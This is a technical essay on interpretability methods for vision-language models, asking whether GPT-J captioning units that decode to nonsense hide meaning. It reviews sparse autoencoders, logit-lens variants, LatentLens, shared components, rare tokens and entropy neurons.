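A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that describe a layer on all kinds of inputs, not just on the best images for one unit. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, of which only a few are active at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction like this:

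$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here *x* is the original vector, *b* a constant, d_i a learned direction and f_i(x) its activation, which can't be negative. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows with the activations. The directions together form the dictionary, and researchers usually call each one a feature. A dictionary can have many more features than *x* has dimensions, so it can in principle separate concepts stored in superposition.

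In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built dictionaries for the layers of three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained to classify images. They replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest activations, then described and categorised 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

To compare how interpretable features and neurons are, they rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which were features and which were neurons. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0. Sixteen people from outside the field took part in a similar study. Both groups rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

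The autoencoders work on the residual stream, so the "neurons" here seem to be its individual dimensions rather than the hidden units of an MLP block. Features can outperform these dimensions more easily because single dimensions of the residual stream have no special role. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much features would outperform units like those in GPT-J.

### Early features that only seem unreadable

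Many features in the first layers look uninterpretable if one compares only the whole images that activate them most. Kim and colleagues found that they make sense when one looks at single patches. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside one patch rather than falling across several. Its most activating photographs might show buildings, furniture or road signs, and a viewer who didn't know which patch to look at would find no common theme.

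Kim and colleagues showed the most activating patch and class alongside the whole image. Some early features detect colours, lines or curves at particular angles, and others respond to fixed rows, columns or patches of the image. Later features more often respond to objects and their parts. For example, one in the sixth layer responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

Ratings were lowest in the middle layers. Features there included the gap between two objects and vanishing points in perspective, which raters could recognise only with much effort. A feature that seems unreadable may therefore have a clear meaning that the usual display hides or that takes longer to see.

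In GPT-J, looking at patches could reveal what activates an unreadable unit but, as with PURE, it wouldn't change the unit's list of tokens.

### Do the networks use these directions?

Kim and colleagues also tested whether small sets of features could account for a classification. For each image, they selected the features that mattered most to the correct class in every layer and replaced the others with their median activations. Faithfulness is the share of the class's logit that this reduced network recovers, on a scale where 0 means that every feature has its median value and 100 means that the network is intact. The table gives averages over different numbers of selected features or neurons, for 1,500 ImageNet images:

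| Encoder | Selected neurons | Random features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 61.4% | 30.2% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 27.5% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 27.0% | 82.3% |

A few directions reproduce most of the output, while the same number of neurons reproduces much less. This comparison is better evidence than the ratings because it measures what the network does.

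Removing one direction can also have a specific effect. The image classifier had learned to associate graffiti with freight cars, because the two often appear together in ImageNet. Kim and colleagues found a graffiti feature that contributed to the freight car class and removed it. Across seven classes with similar problems, such removals raised a score from 0.854 to 0.904. The score measures how well the classifier distinguishes real members of a class from images that contain only the misleading feature. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

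All these networks are image encoders or classifiers. The closest evidence for a language model like GPT-J comes from Templeton and colleagues, who trained dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. The dictionaries learned only from text, yet some features also respond to pictures. One, for example, is active on both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. At least one language model therefore has directions for visual concepts, whether or not any single unit is readable. GPT-J, however, was not trained on images, so this support is only indirect.

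### What the dictionaries leave out

No dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly. Kim and colleagues kept dictionaries that left less than 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues left at most 35 per cent unexplained. Variance is measured in squared lengths, so the error is proportionally larger when measured by length. With 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, the error vector is typically 39 per cent as long as the activation's deviation from its average, and with 35 per cent unexplained, it is typically 59 per cent as long.

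The missing part may affect the output. Kim and colleagues include each layer's error as a separate component in their analysis. In the network they traced for a feature that detects the left side of objects, one of the important components was such an error term, so part of the calculation ran through a component that has no description.

Larger dictionaries don't automatically solve this. Templeton and colleagues trained three, and the largest had about 34 million features. Roughly 65 per cent of these were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million working features. They call their collection of features incomplete and say they lack rigorous ways to check whether features faithfully capture the model's computations.

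Some features are also active on a large share of inputs and are hard to describe. If L9.u15864 does much the same thing on most photographs, a dictionary for GPT-J might represent its contribution with such a feature, which would leave a direction to explain instead of a unit. But a feature that is active on many different images can still have a simple explanation. For example, Kim and colleagues found position features that respond to a particular place in the image, regardless of what the image shows. Averaging their activations at each patch makes this obvious.

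A sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends partly on the training run. Kim and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A readable direction is therefore not necessarily one of the network's own basic parts.

Researchers have also reported similar readability scores for dictionaries trained on networks with random weights. Even a random network usually turns similar inputs into similar activations, so a dictionary can find coherent groups that come from the data rather than from anything the network learned. High readability scores alone therefore can't establish that a network uses a direction.

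Causal tests offer the best reply. Removing the graffiti feature from a trained classifier changed its mistakes in the expected way, whereas a random network has no learned skill to explain. Such tests support particular directions, but they don't validate every readable feature in a dictionary.

### Testing the captioning units together

For GPT-J, the most direct test would be to decode a group of unreadable units together. This would mean multiplying each unit's output vector by its activation at one patch of a horse photograph, adding the results and applying the unembedding matrix. If the meaning is spread over these units, words about horses should appear at the top of the combined list even though they are missing from the individual lists.

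The way the units are selected could by itself make this test succeed. If one takes 16,384 random vectors and keeps the 100 with the highest cosine with the row for "horse", their average cosine is only about 0.044, so each looks like noise. Yet their sum has a cosine of about 0.40 with "horse", far above the best chance match of 0.073. Selecting units by attribution score works partly in the same way, because it favours units that raise the noun's logit.

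One safeguard would be to choose units that are more active on photographs of horses than on other photographs, without using the word "horse". Another would be to apply the same selection to random vectors and see whether the real units produce a clearer list.

Joint ablation would support the idea that meaning is spread over many units only if its effect were specific. Removing the unreadable units chosen from horse photographs should lower the probability of "horse" in new horse photographs more than it lowers "boat" in boat photographs or "pizza" in pizza photographs. It should also lower "horse" more than removing equally active units chosen from photographs of other subjects does. If the probability of every caption fell equally, the units would more likely have a general function, as OpenCLIP's register neurons do.

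*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) offers a more precise method. In its worked example, a small network stores two inputs in two hidden units but mixes them, so neither unit corresponds to either input. Testing the units one at a time leads to the false conclusion that the network doesn't represent the inputs separately. With a different choice of axes, each coordinate equals one of the inputs.

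One can test such a direction by running the network on one input, recording the value along the direction and inserting it into a run on another input. In GPT-J, one could find the direction that the unreadable units share on horse photographs and transfer its value to a run on a photograph of a boat. If the caption then mentioned a horse, this would indicate that the units carry that concept together. Transferring the rest of their output, without the shared direction, should have little effect.

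Schwettmann and colleagues came closest to a joint test with their ablations, but they don't report ablating only unreadable units, and they decoded each unit separately. So their results can't show whether the unreadable units share a meaning.

If joint decoding produced a clear word and passed these checks, that would be strong evidence that the meaning is spread over many units. A list of fragments would be harder to interpret, because the units might share no concept, or they might share one that the unembedding matrix can't decode so early in the network.

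## Does the decoding method itself produce the nonsense?

Training fits the unembedding matrix to the output of the last layer. Decoding a unit applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, such as layer 5 or layer 12. Schwettmann and colleagues call it a "simplifying assumption" that this works at any layer. If the assumption is wrong for some units, they could have a clear meaning and still decode to fragments such as "onds" and "rog".

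The decoding method could be wrong because earlier layers encode concepts in different directions from the last layer. It could also mislead because the vocabulary contains only words and pieces of words, or because many vectors share a large component that favours the same few tokens whatever else the vectors contain.

### Middle layers use other coordinates

The logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers. *VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) attributes this to the later layers, which gradually change the directions and scale of the residual stream. An early vector may already contain the eventual prediction, but in a form that the final matrix can't decode.

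For example, suppose a two-dimensional residual stream has unembedding rows (1, 0) for "horse" and (0, 1) for ";". A unit in an early layer adds (0, 1). In response, a later layer adds (2, −1), so the final vector is (2, 0). Decoding the unit gives "horse" a score of 0 and ";" a score of 1, but decoding the final vector gives "horse" a score of 2 and ";" a score of 0.

The attribution score for "horse" would be high because the gradient runs back through all the later layers. Decoding leaves those layers out, so a unit like this would have a high score and a misleading list of tokens.

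In the captioning system, decoding leaves out even more. The attribution scores are for image patches, but GPT-J produces the caption at positions after the image. As with the second-order effects in CLIP, what a unit adds at a patch passes through later attention heads, which change it. The decoded list is a good description only if the direction stays roughly the same.

The decoding method often seems to work, since half of the high-scoring units pass the readability test and many of their word lists fit the photographs. The water unit and the unit with the newsletter words are both in layer 12, so a mismatch that affected every direction in a layer equally couldn't explain why only the water unit is readable.

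### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced the unembedding matrix with a library of vectors from real phrases. They ran 2.99 million short image descriptions from the Visual Genome dataset through a language model and stored the vectors it computed for the words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples per vocabulary token. To describe a visual token, they looked for the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. For example, one patch of a tower matched the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

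The library contains vectors from several depths, so a visual token from a middle layer can match other middle-layer vectors. Krojer and colleagues compared this method with the logit lens and with embedding lookup, which finds the nearest word vectors at the language model's input.

They built nine models by combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). As in the 2023 captioning system, they trained only the connection between the image encoder and the language model. They also tested six existing systems, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, for a total of 15 models.

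GPT-5 judged 100 random patches per model and layer. For each patch, it received the image, with a red box around the patch and its neighbours, and five words from one of the methods. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word described something in the box, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. Krojer and colleagues checked 1,020 of these judgements by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4 per cent. Cohen's κ was 0.68, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

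| Method | What it compares a visual token with | Interpretable visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | vectors of words in context | 68% |
| Embedding lookup | word vectors at the input | 32% |
| Logit lens | rows of the unembedding matrix | 24% |

The results for different layers fit the idea that the coordinates change from layer to layer. In the nine purpose-built models, the logit lens made less than 25 per cent of visual tokens interpretable in the lower layers. In the three with OLMo, this rose to between 60 and 80 per cent near the final layer. LatentLens stayed between 60 and 85 per cent at almost every depth, but averaged only 33 to 35 per cent on two of the larger existing systems, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

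Some logit lens outputs look much like those for GPT-J's unreadable units. For one randomly chosen patch in layer 16 of a Qwen2 model, the logit lens gave "chantment" and "onUpdate", while the closest phrases in LatentLens described a house, a building and the roof of a residence.

The logit lens can also give a sensible word that doesn't describe the patch, because the unembedding matrix predicts the next token. On an image of written text, LatentLens identified one visual token as "couch", but the logit lens gave "potato".

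### How much of the 68 per cent is chance?

The library makes nonsense unlikely because its 26,862 different tokens all come from image captions. Even a meaningless vector would usually match something like "white" or "background", and code and web boilerplate can hardly ever appear. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may partly explain why nouns make up 45 to 50 per cent of the matches.

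They also tested smaller libraries. With 1 per cent of the stored vectors, the share of interpretable visual tokens in three models fell only from 72 to 67 per cent. This shows that the library's size matters little, but the remaining vectors still came from image captions, so the test doesn't show whether the library's subject matter affects the result.

A control with random vectors would show how often such words fit by accident, but Krojer and colleagues don't report one. The closest substitute is a model whose connection had trained for only 100 steps, in which LatentLens made 11.7 per cent of visual tokens interpretable.

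Another of their experiments suggests that the chance level could be higher. When they trained a connection only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the image, the share of interpretable visual tokens fell from 72.3 to 38.1 per cent. For these remaining tokens, GPT-5 had accepted a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of the 68 per cent may also be generic matches of this kind.

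LatentLens has another advantage in the comparison because it joins word pieces before GPT-5 judges them, so "b", "elf" and "ry" become "belfry". The other two methods provide single tokens, which are harder to recognise.

A stricter test would show GPT-5 the words from one photograph with a patch from another, much as Schwettmann and colleagues paired units and photographs at random when they used CLIPScore. Even so, the gap between 68 and 24 per cent is large, and the untrained connection did far worse than the trained one, so the logit lens probably misses a good deal of readable content.

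### Does a learned translation help?

If the problem is a change of coordinates, one could try to learn the translation. The tuned lens does this with a small trained map for each layer, which it applies before the unembedding matrix:

$$\hat{h} = h + Wh + b$$

Training adjusts W and b until the resulting probabilities match those that the model itself computes at its last layer. Krojer and colleagues trained such maps on about 1.15 million visual tokens for four of their models. The table shows the percentage of interpretable visual tokens, averaged over layers:

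| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3 with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens improved results slightly in one model and worsened them in the other three. In OLMo with CLIP, it improved results for the early layers but lowered them by 31 to 44 points for layers 24 to 31. This is surprising, because W starts at zero and training penalises large weights, so the map should have stayed close to the plain logit lens.

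He and colleagues had more success with a similar lens that uses a small nonlinear network. They measured how often the name of a small object, or a synonym, appeared among the decoded tokens at the object's location. The rate was 0.567 for vectors taken before the language model's first layer, and 0.582 when they decoded the actual final-layer vectors. But they didn't test the plain logit lens on the same early vectors, so we can't tell how much the network helped.

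These results don't necessarily conflict, because a tuned lens learns to imitate the final layer. In the first three models in the table, the logit lens remained poor even in late layers, so even a perfect imitation would be hard to read. The systems that He and colleagues used had language models that had also learned from images, and their final layers may be easier to read at image patches. GPT-J is more like the first group, because it learned only from text and the linear layer was trained to produce correct captions, not readable vectors at the patches.

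In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) attribute blurry logit lens maps to the vectors rather than the lens. They argue that visual tokens lose their connection to their own patches as attention mixes them with text. They added a training objective that raises the probability of "cat", for example, at patches inside a box around a cat and lowers it elsewhere. After this training, the logit lens produced much sharper maps for Qwen2.5-VL.

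This shows that training can make visual tokens easier to read, but not whether the information was missing before or only encoded differently. Mixing with text also can't explain much when the image comes first, because, as *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out, visual tokens then can't attend to the question that follows them. Visual tokens could still lose local detail by mixing with each other.

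### The image prompts of 2023

Embedding lookup produced the earlier finding that GPT-J's visual tokens have no fitting words near them. For 1,000 photographs, the five nearest tokens had an average CLIPScore of 19.17, compared with 19.22 for the neighbours of random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human descriptions. Schwettmann and colleagues took this as evidence that the translation into language happens inside GPT-J.

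Embedding lookup works much better in some models than in others. Krojer and colleagues found that it made 34 to 62 per cent of visual tokens interpretable in models with OLMo, but less than 20 per cent in those with Qwen2. It may also work badly in GPT-J.

The newer study also suggests a reason. When visual tokens enter a language model, they tend to resemble word vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, more than those at its input. The vector for a patch showing a horse could therefore be close to what GPT-J computes for "horse" after several layers, but far from its input vector for "horse". Embedding lookup would then miss a recognisable meaning in the patch's vector.

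The 2023 measurements can still be right, but the conclusion that GPT-J has to translate the patches before they carry readable meaning is now in doubt. Two unusual features of the 2023 system don't seem to prevent visual tokens from being readable at the input. The first is that BEIT learned without language. DINOv2 did too, and LatentLens worked well on all three models that used it. The second is that the system connected BEIT to GPT-J with a single linear layer. When Krojer and colleagues replaced their three-layer network with a linear one in OLMo with CLIP, the result changed by only 0.2 points.

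The LatentLens paper didn't test GPT-J with BEIT, so the question remains open for the system with the unreadable units. If LatentLens did find readable meanings in that system's 196 visual tokens, GPT-J's units would still affect the caption, as the ablations show, but there would be less reason to assume that they mainly turn pictures into words.

### The vocabulary contains only pieces

Even a vector in the right coordinates can be decoded only into single tokens. If a model splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", a unit that helps write the word might promote only "b". It would then look like a unit for a letter, as some of MiniGPT-4's pizza units do.

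A possible remedy is to ignore most of the vocabulary. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, decoded the final-layer vectors of 173,173 visual tokens from 500 COCO photographs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They counted how often the top tokens included the name of an object in the photograph, first with all 151,665 tokens and then with only 176 object words from 62 categories:

| Candidates | Correct object in first place | Correct object in the top 30 |
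|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 2.03% | 21.72% |
| 176 object words | 40.44% | 89.24% |

Some of this large improvement may be luck, because a shorter list makes chance hits more likely. Suppose a photograph contains three of the 62 categories, which together account for eight or nine of the 176 words. A randomly chosen word would be correct about 5 per cent of the time, and 30 random words would include a correct one about 80 per cent of the time. So the 89 per cent for the top 30 isn't much better than chance.

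The 40 per cent for first place is well above random choice, but a method that always answered "man" would be right about as often, because people appear in roughly half of COCO's photographs. One would need to compare each visual token's words with the objects in other photographs to know how much the restriction reveals.

Veikherman and colleagues deal with this problem better by comparing the ranks of a restricted list of words. To test whether a car's visual tokens indicate that it is yellow, they find the rank of "yellow" in the decoded list and compare it with the ranks of other colours. The score is the share of competing words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" ranks 900th, "blue" ranks 700th, and "red", "green" and "white" all rank below 2,000th, the score is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Nonsense in the first 600 places does not affect the score.

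A simple trained classifier combined the scores from all layers and was tested on objects and their colours, materials and shapes. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a correct example gets a higher score than an incorrect one, was 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The decoded ranks therefore contain a lot of information about the image that a list of top tokens can leave out.

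The same idea could help with GPT-J's units. A unit that decodes to "onds" and "rog" might still rank "horse" above most other animals. As with decoding units together, researchers would have to choose the units without using their attribution scores for "horse".

### Directions that many vectors share

Nonsense can also come from a component that has little to do with the image but is present in almost every vector. For example, a patch showing a horse might have the vector (5, 1), and a patch showing a boat might have (5, −1). The first coordinate is the shared component, and the second distinguishes horses from boats.

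| Token | Row in the unembedding matrix | Horse patch | Boat patch | Horse patch without the shared part | Boat patch without the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | (1, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| the | (0.9, 0) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| horse | (0.2, 2) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| boat | (0.2, −2) | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

Both patches decode to a comma and "the". Once we set the first coordinate to zero, the right word comes first for each.

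Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, found something similar in real models. They took the vectors of words in image captions and calculated their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first few were nearly the same for different collections of captions. They then removed these directions from the visual tokens:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

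Here v is the visual token's vector, m is the average caption vector and k_i is the i-th principal component.

Saini and colleagues show 11 patches from four images, decoded near the end of the language model. Before they removed the shared component, the top tokens were mainly punctuation and words such as "a", "in" and "by". One was a special marker that opens a reference to an object. After the removal, eight of the 11 patches decoded to names of things, including "bench", "doorway", "deck" and "refrigerator", and two others to "open" and "blue". The researchers don't report how often this works, so the examples show only that a shared component can hide a readable word. Since the examples come from the last layers, a change of coordinates is unlikely to be the main cause of the nonsense.

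The shared component affects the model's captions as well as the decoded tokens. Removing it lowered the share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions that mentioned an absent object from 35.2 to 29.8 per cent, while the model mentioned about as many of the objects that were present. Because the removal changes what the language model computes, the new tokens may partly reflect a different computation as well as a clearer reading of the old one.

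The same correction probably wouldn't make sense of most of GPT-J's unreadable units. A shared component should give many units the same top tokens, but the unreadable lists described earlier have little in common. The triple quotation mark and "Will" each occur in two lists, but most of the other tokens occur only once. A single shared direction could therefore explain some of these tokens, but not most of the lists. This could be tested by subtracting the average output vector of a layer's units from each unit's vector and decoding the results again.

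### Tokens that rarely occur in training

Some of the fragments may come from tokens that rarely appeared in GPT-J's training data. The tokenizer's vocabulary began with single bytes and grew by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one, and the intermediate pieces stayed in the vocabulary. Once "yesterday" has its own token, a piece such as "terday" occurs mainly in misspellings and unusual text.

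This may explain L12.u8390, the unit that decodes to "terday" and the ends of four other common words. All five could be leftovers from building longer tokens, as could "lihood" in the list for L9.u15864. Other tokens may be rare because GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, so a string that was common in GPT-2's training text could be almost absent from GPT-J's.

Rare tokens can score highly because of the way training changes the unembedding matrix. The standard objective raises the probability of the correct next token. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki write out its derivative for their own version, and the same calculation gives the change in the row u_t of token t after one example:

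$$\Delta u_t = \eta\,(c_t - p_t)\,h$$

Here h is the final hidden vector, η is the learning rate, p_t is the probability the model gave token t, and c_t is 1 if t was the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

For a token that is never correct, c_t is always 0, so each training step moves its row away from the current hidden vector. The steps become tiny once the token's predicted probability is close to zero. Its row is then roughly its random starting values minus a multiple of a typical hidden vector.

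Rare tokens would all share this second part, so a vector that points away from the typical hidden vector would give high scores to many of them, however little else they have in common. A unit with such an output vector would decode to a list of rare tokens, even if its function had nothing to do with any of them.

This follows from a simplified version of the training rule and hasn't been measured in GPT-J. Other parts of training, such as a penalty on large weights, could weaken the effect. An easy test would be to count how often the tokens of readable and unreadable units occur in a sample of GPT-J's training text, then remove the rarest tokens from the vocabulary and decode the units again. If words about the photographs moved to the top, rare tokens had been outranking them.

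### From whole vectors to single units

All these studies decode whole hidden vectors, so their success doesn't mean that single units would become readable. A hidden vector is the sum of many contributions, so it can be readable even if most of the units that add to it are not.

Much of what LatentLens reads may already be present in the input vectors rather than come from the units. In the nine models with frozen language models, visual tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their input vectors through the middle layers. At 0.8, 64 per cent of a vector's squared length lies along its input direction. Visual tokens also have much longer vectors than text tokens, often by a factor of ten to a hundred, so each layer's additions may change them relatively little. Most of the meaning of a readable vector in layer 12 may therefore come from the image encoder and the connection.

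Interpretable visual tokens are not necessarily more useful to the model. The models with DINOv2 had about as many interpretable visual tokens as the others, but their captions scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for those with CLIP or SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues tried setting either interpretable or uninterpretable visual tokens to zero, but considered the results too preliminary to publish. They say they don't know whether the meanings LatentLens finds influence the output.

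They also noticed in early experiments that uninterpretable visual tokens were often in the background and shared the same nearest words. They wondered whether these tokens were similar to registers. If so, even a better decoding method might not find local content in them, because there might be none.

Some of the methods could work on single units, though. The tuned lens is a good candidate because its map is linear apart from the constant b. If a unit adds its output vector w_k to the residual stream, the translated vector changes by:

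$$(I + W)\,w_k$$

One can decode this translated vector instead of w_k. The nonlinear version by He and colleagues doesn't allow this, because the effect of adding w_k depends on the rest of the vector. With LatentLens, one could subtract the average of the stored vectors before comparing them with w_k, so that a component shared by all words doesn't determine the match.

For GPT-J, the lens would have to be trained on ordinary text, where the final layer produces meaningful predictions. One could then use it to decode the units that failed the readability test, along with random vectors of the same length. If many more units than random vectors became readable, and the units' new words fitted the photographs, the original decoding would have caused at least part of the nonsense.

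## Do some units do work that no word describes?

Some units in language models have a general effect, such as making a prediction less confident, instead of promoting particular words. Such a unit could have a high attribution score and still decode to nonsense, because attribution and decoding measure different parts of a unit's effect.

### Direct and total effect

A unit's output vector stays in the residual stream until the end of the network, where the unembedding matrix converts it into changes in the logits. These changes are the unit's direct effect. Every later layer also takes the residual stream as input, so the unit changes what those layers add to it. The total effect includes both the direct effect and the effect of these later changes on the logits.

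Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each logit as a sum of what the different parts of the network contribute. The gradient of that sum for unit k in layer ℓ of GPT-J, leaving out the final rescaling step, splits into two terms:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k} = \underbrace{u_c\cdot w_k}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{28} u_c\cdot\frac{\partial\,(a^{j}+m^{j})}{\partial A_k}}_{\text{through later layers}}$$

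Here u_c is the unembedding row for token c, and a^j and m^j are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer j add. Decoding calculates the direct term for every token and ignores the other one. The attribution score uses the whole gradient. (Schwettmann and colleagues take the gradient before GELU, which multiplies both terms by the same slope.)

In the earlier example, a later layer turned a unit's push towards ";" into a push towards "horse". The direct term for "horse" is 0 in that case, and the whole effect comes from the second term.

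A unit in layer 9 of GPT-J has 19 layers after it. Its influence can pass through or skip each of these layers, so it has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 routes to the output, only one of which is direct. Most of these routes probably carry very little influence, but nothing in the architecture keeps their combined effect small.

The direct term is zero for the captioning units because they add their vectors at image patches, while GPT-J predicts the noun at a later position. Their whole attribution score therefore comes from the second term. Decoding describes how a unit would change the next-token prediction at its own patch, but that prediction never becomes part of the caption.

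The later layers may pass on a unit's direction mostly unchanged, as they seem to do for the water unit, or they may use its output for something other than a concept.

### Units that make a prediction less certain

The best-understood units of this kind are in the last layer of text models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for them among the units with the largest weights in a version of GPT-2 Medium. Training penalised large weights, so they expected units that kept large weights to be useful. Most of these units just responded to the start of the text. The unit with the fifteenth-largest weights was in the last layer, and its decoding scores varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other unit in the model, so it hardly favoured any token over another.

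Only two steps come after the last layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average and rescales the result to a standard length, and then the unembedding matrix computes the logits. Since the unit had almost no direct effect on the logits, Gurnee and colleagues suspected that it worked through the rescaling. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the vector before normalisation became much longer. The ranking of the correct next token hardly changed, but the probabilities became more even. They called such units entropy neurons because entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability.

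In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the 768-dimensional input space of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular directions and calculated how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along each one. For about a dozen directions, the stretch factor is close to zero, so even a long vector along them leaves all 50,257 logits almost unchanged. These directions form what Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space, and the output vectors of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely inside it.

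For example, suppose the vector before normalisation has a length of 100 and "horse" leads "pony" by 5 logits. An entropy neuron now adds a vector of length 75 in the null space, at right angles to the rest. The new length is:

$$\sqrt{100^2+75^2}=125$$

The unembedding matrix maps the added vector to zero, but the vector raises the number that normalisation divides by from 100 to 125. All the logits therefore shrink to 80 per cent of their previous values (ignoring constant terms), and the gap between "horse" and "pony" falls from 5 to 4. The odds of "horse" over "pony" fall from e⁵, about 148 to 1, to e⁴, about 55 to 1. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, with "horse" still first.

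Decoding this unit would give every token a score near zero. Its top ten tokens would depend on tiny, accidental differences between scores, as with unit B in the first toy network.

### Testing the role of normalisation

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a unit's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen units in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all.

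The small direct effect is partly a result of selection, because Stolfo and colleagues picked these six units for their weak influence on the logits. Selection doesn't explain why they still affected the loss when the divisor could change.

They found similar units in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Normalisation accounts for about 80 per cent of these units' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. GPT-J is probably closer to Pythia than to GPT-2, because the research group EleutherAI released both GPT-J and Pythia and trained them on the same collection of text, the Pile.

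Language models become very confident when a text repeats itself, because they can copy the earlier passage. One of the six units, unit 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, limits this confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. When they stopped the unit from rising above its average for the first half, the entropy in the second half fell by up to 70 per cent. The unit therefore reduces the model's confidence, a function that can be described in a sentence but not by any single token. On ordinary text, it makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong.

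Further evidence comes from Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the changing divisor in every normalisation step of GPT-2 with a constant, one step at a time, and briefly retrained the model after each change. They then ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalisation.

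The ablation also had much less effect on a control model, retrained in the same way but with normalisation left in place, than on the original. Retraining therefore explains part of the drop in the effect, but not its complete disappearance in the model without normalisation. That model was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86. It still predicted text nearly as well, so these units are useful but not essential.

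Normalisation also affects units and attention heads that do promote words. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix and treats the normalisation divisor as fixed. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that this estimate differed from the true direct effect by 49 per cent on average. Without normalisation, the error was zero. But gradient-based estimates of the total effect became no more accurate, so their errors must come mainly from other nonlinear steps.

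### Would an entropy neuron get a high attribution score?

The attribution score for the captioning units measures the effect on one logit, not on its lead over the other logits. For an entropy neuron, this makes the sign of the score almost meaningless. Suppose again that the neuron shrinks all logits to 80 per cent:

| | "horse" | "pony" | Lead of "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive logits, before | 10 | 5 | 5 |
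| Positive logits, after | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Negative logits, before | −20 | −25 | 5 |
| Negative logits, after | −16 | −20 | 4 |

With positive logits, the neuron lowers the logit of "horse" by 2, so its attribution score is negative and it can't be among the top units. With negative logits, it raises the logit by 4 and could rank near the top, even though it lowers the probability of "horse". Before the neuron acts, both cases give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

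One could avoid this by calculating the gradient of a logit's lead over other logits instead of the gradient of that logit alone. Ferrando and colleagues describe such contrastive scores, which are used to explain why a model chose one token over another. If a unit scores high for "horse" but near zero or negative for the lead of "horse" over other animals, it probably isn't a horse unit that decoding failed to identify.

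### Units whose role lies outside the top ten

Other units do have a clear effect on the vocabulary that a list of their ten highest tokens doesn't show. Stolfo and colleagues found some whose effect on a token depends on how common the token is. Overall token frequencies are a sensible guess when a model has no better information, so moving a prediction towards them is another way to express uncertainty.

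To find these units, they took the logarithm of each token's frequency in Pythia's training text and subtracted the average across all tokens. They then ablated units in the last layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, once normally and once while keeping the logits fixed along the resulting pattern. For some units, which they call token-frequency neurons, ablation affected the loss much less when the logits were fixed in this way.

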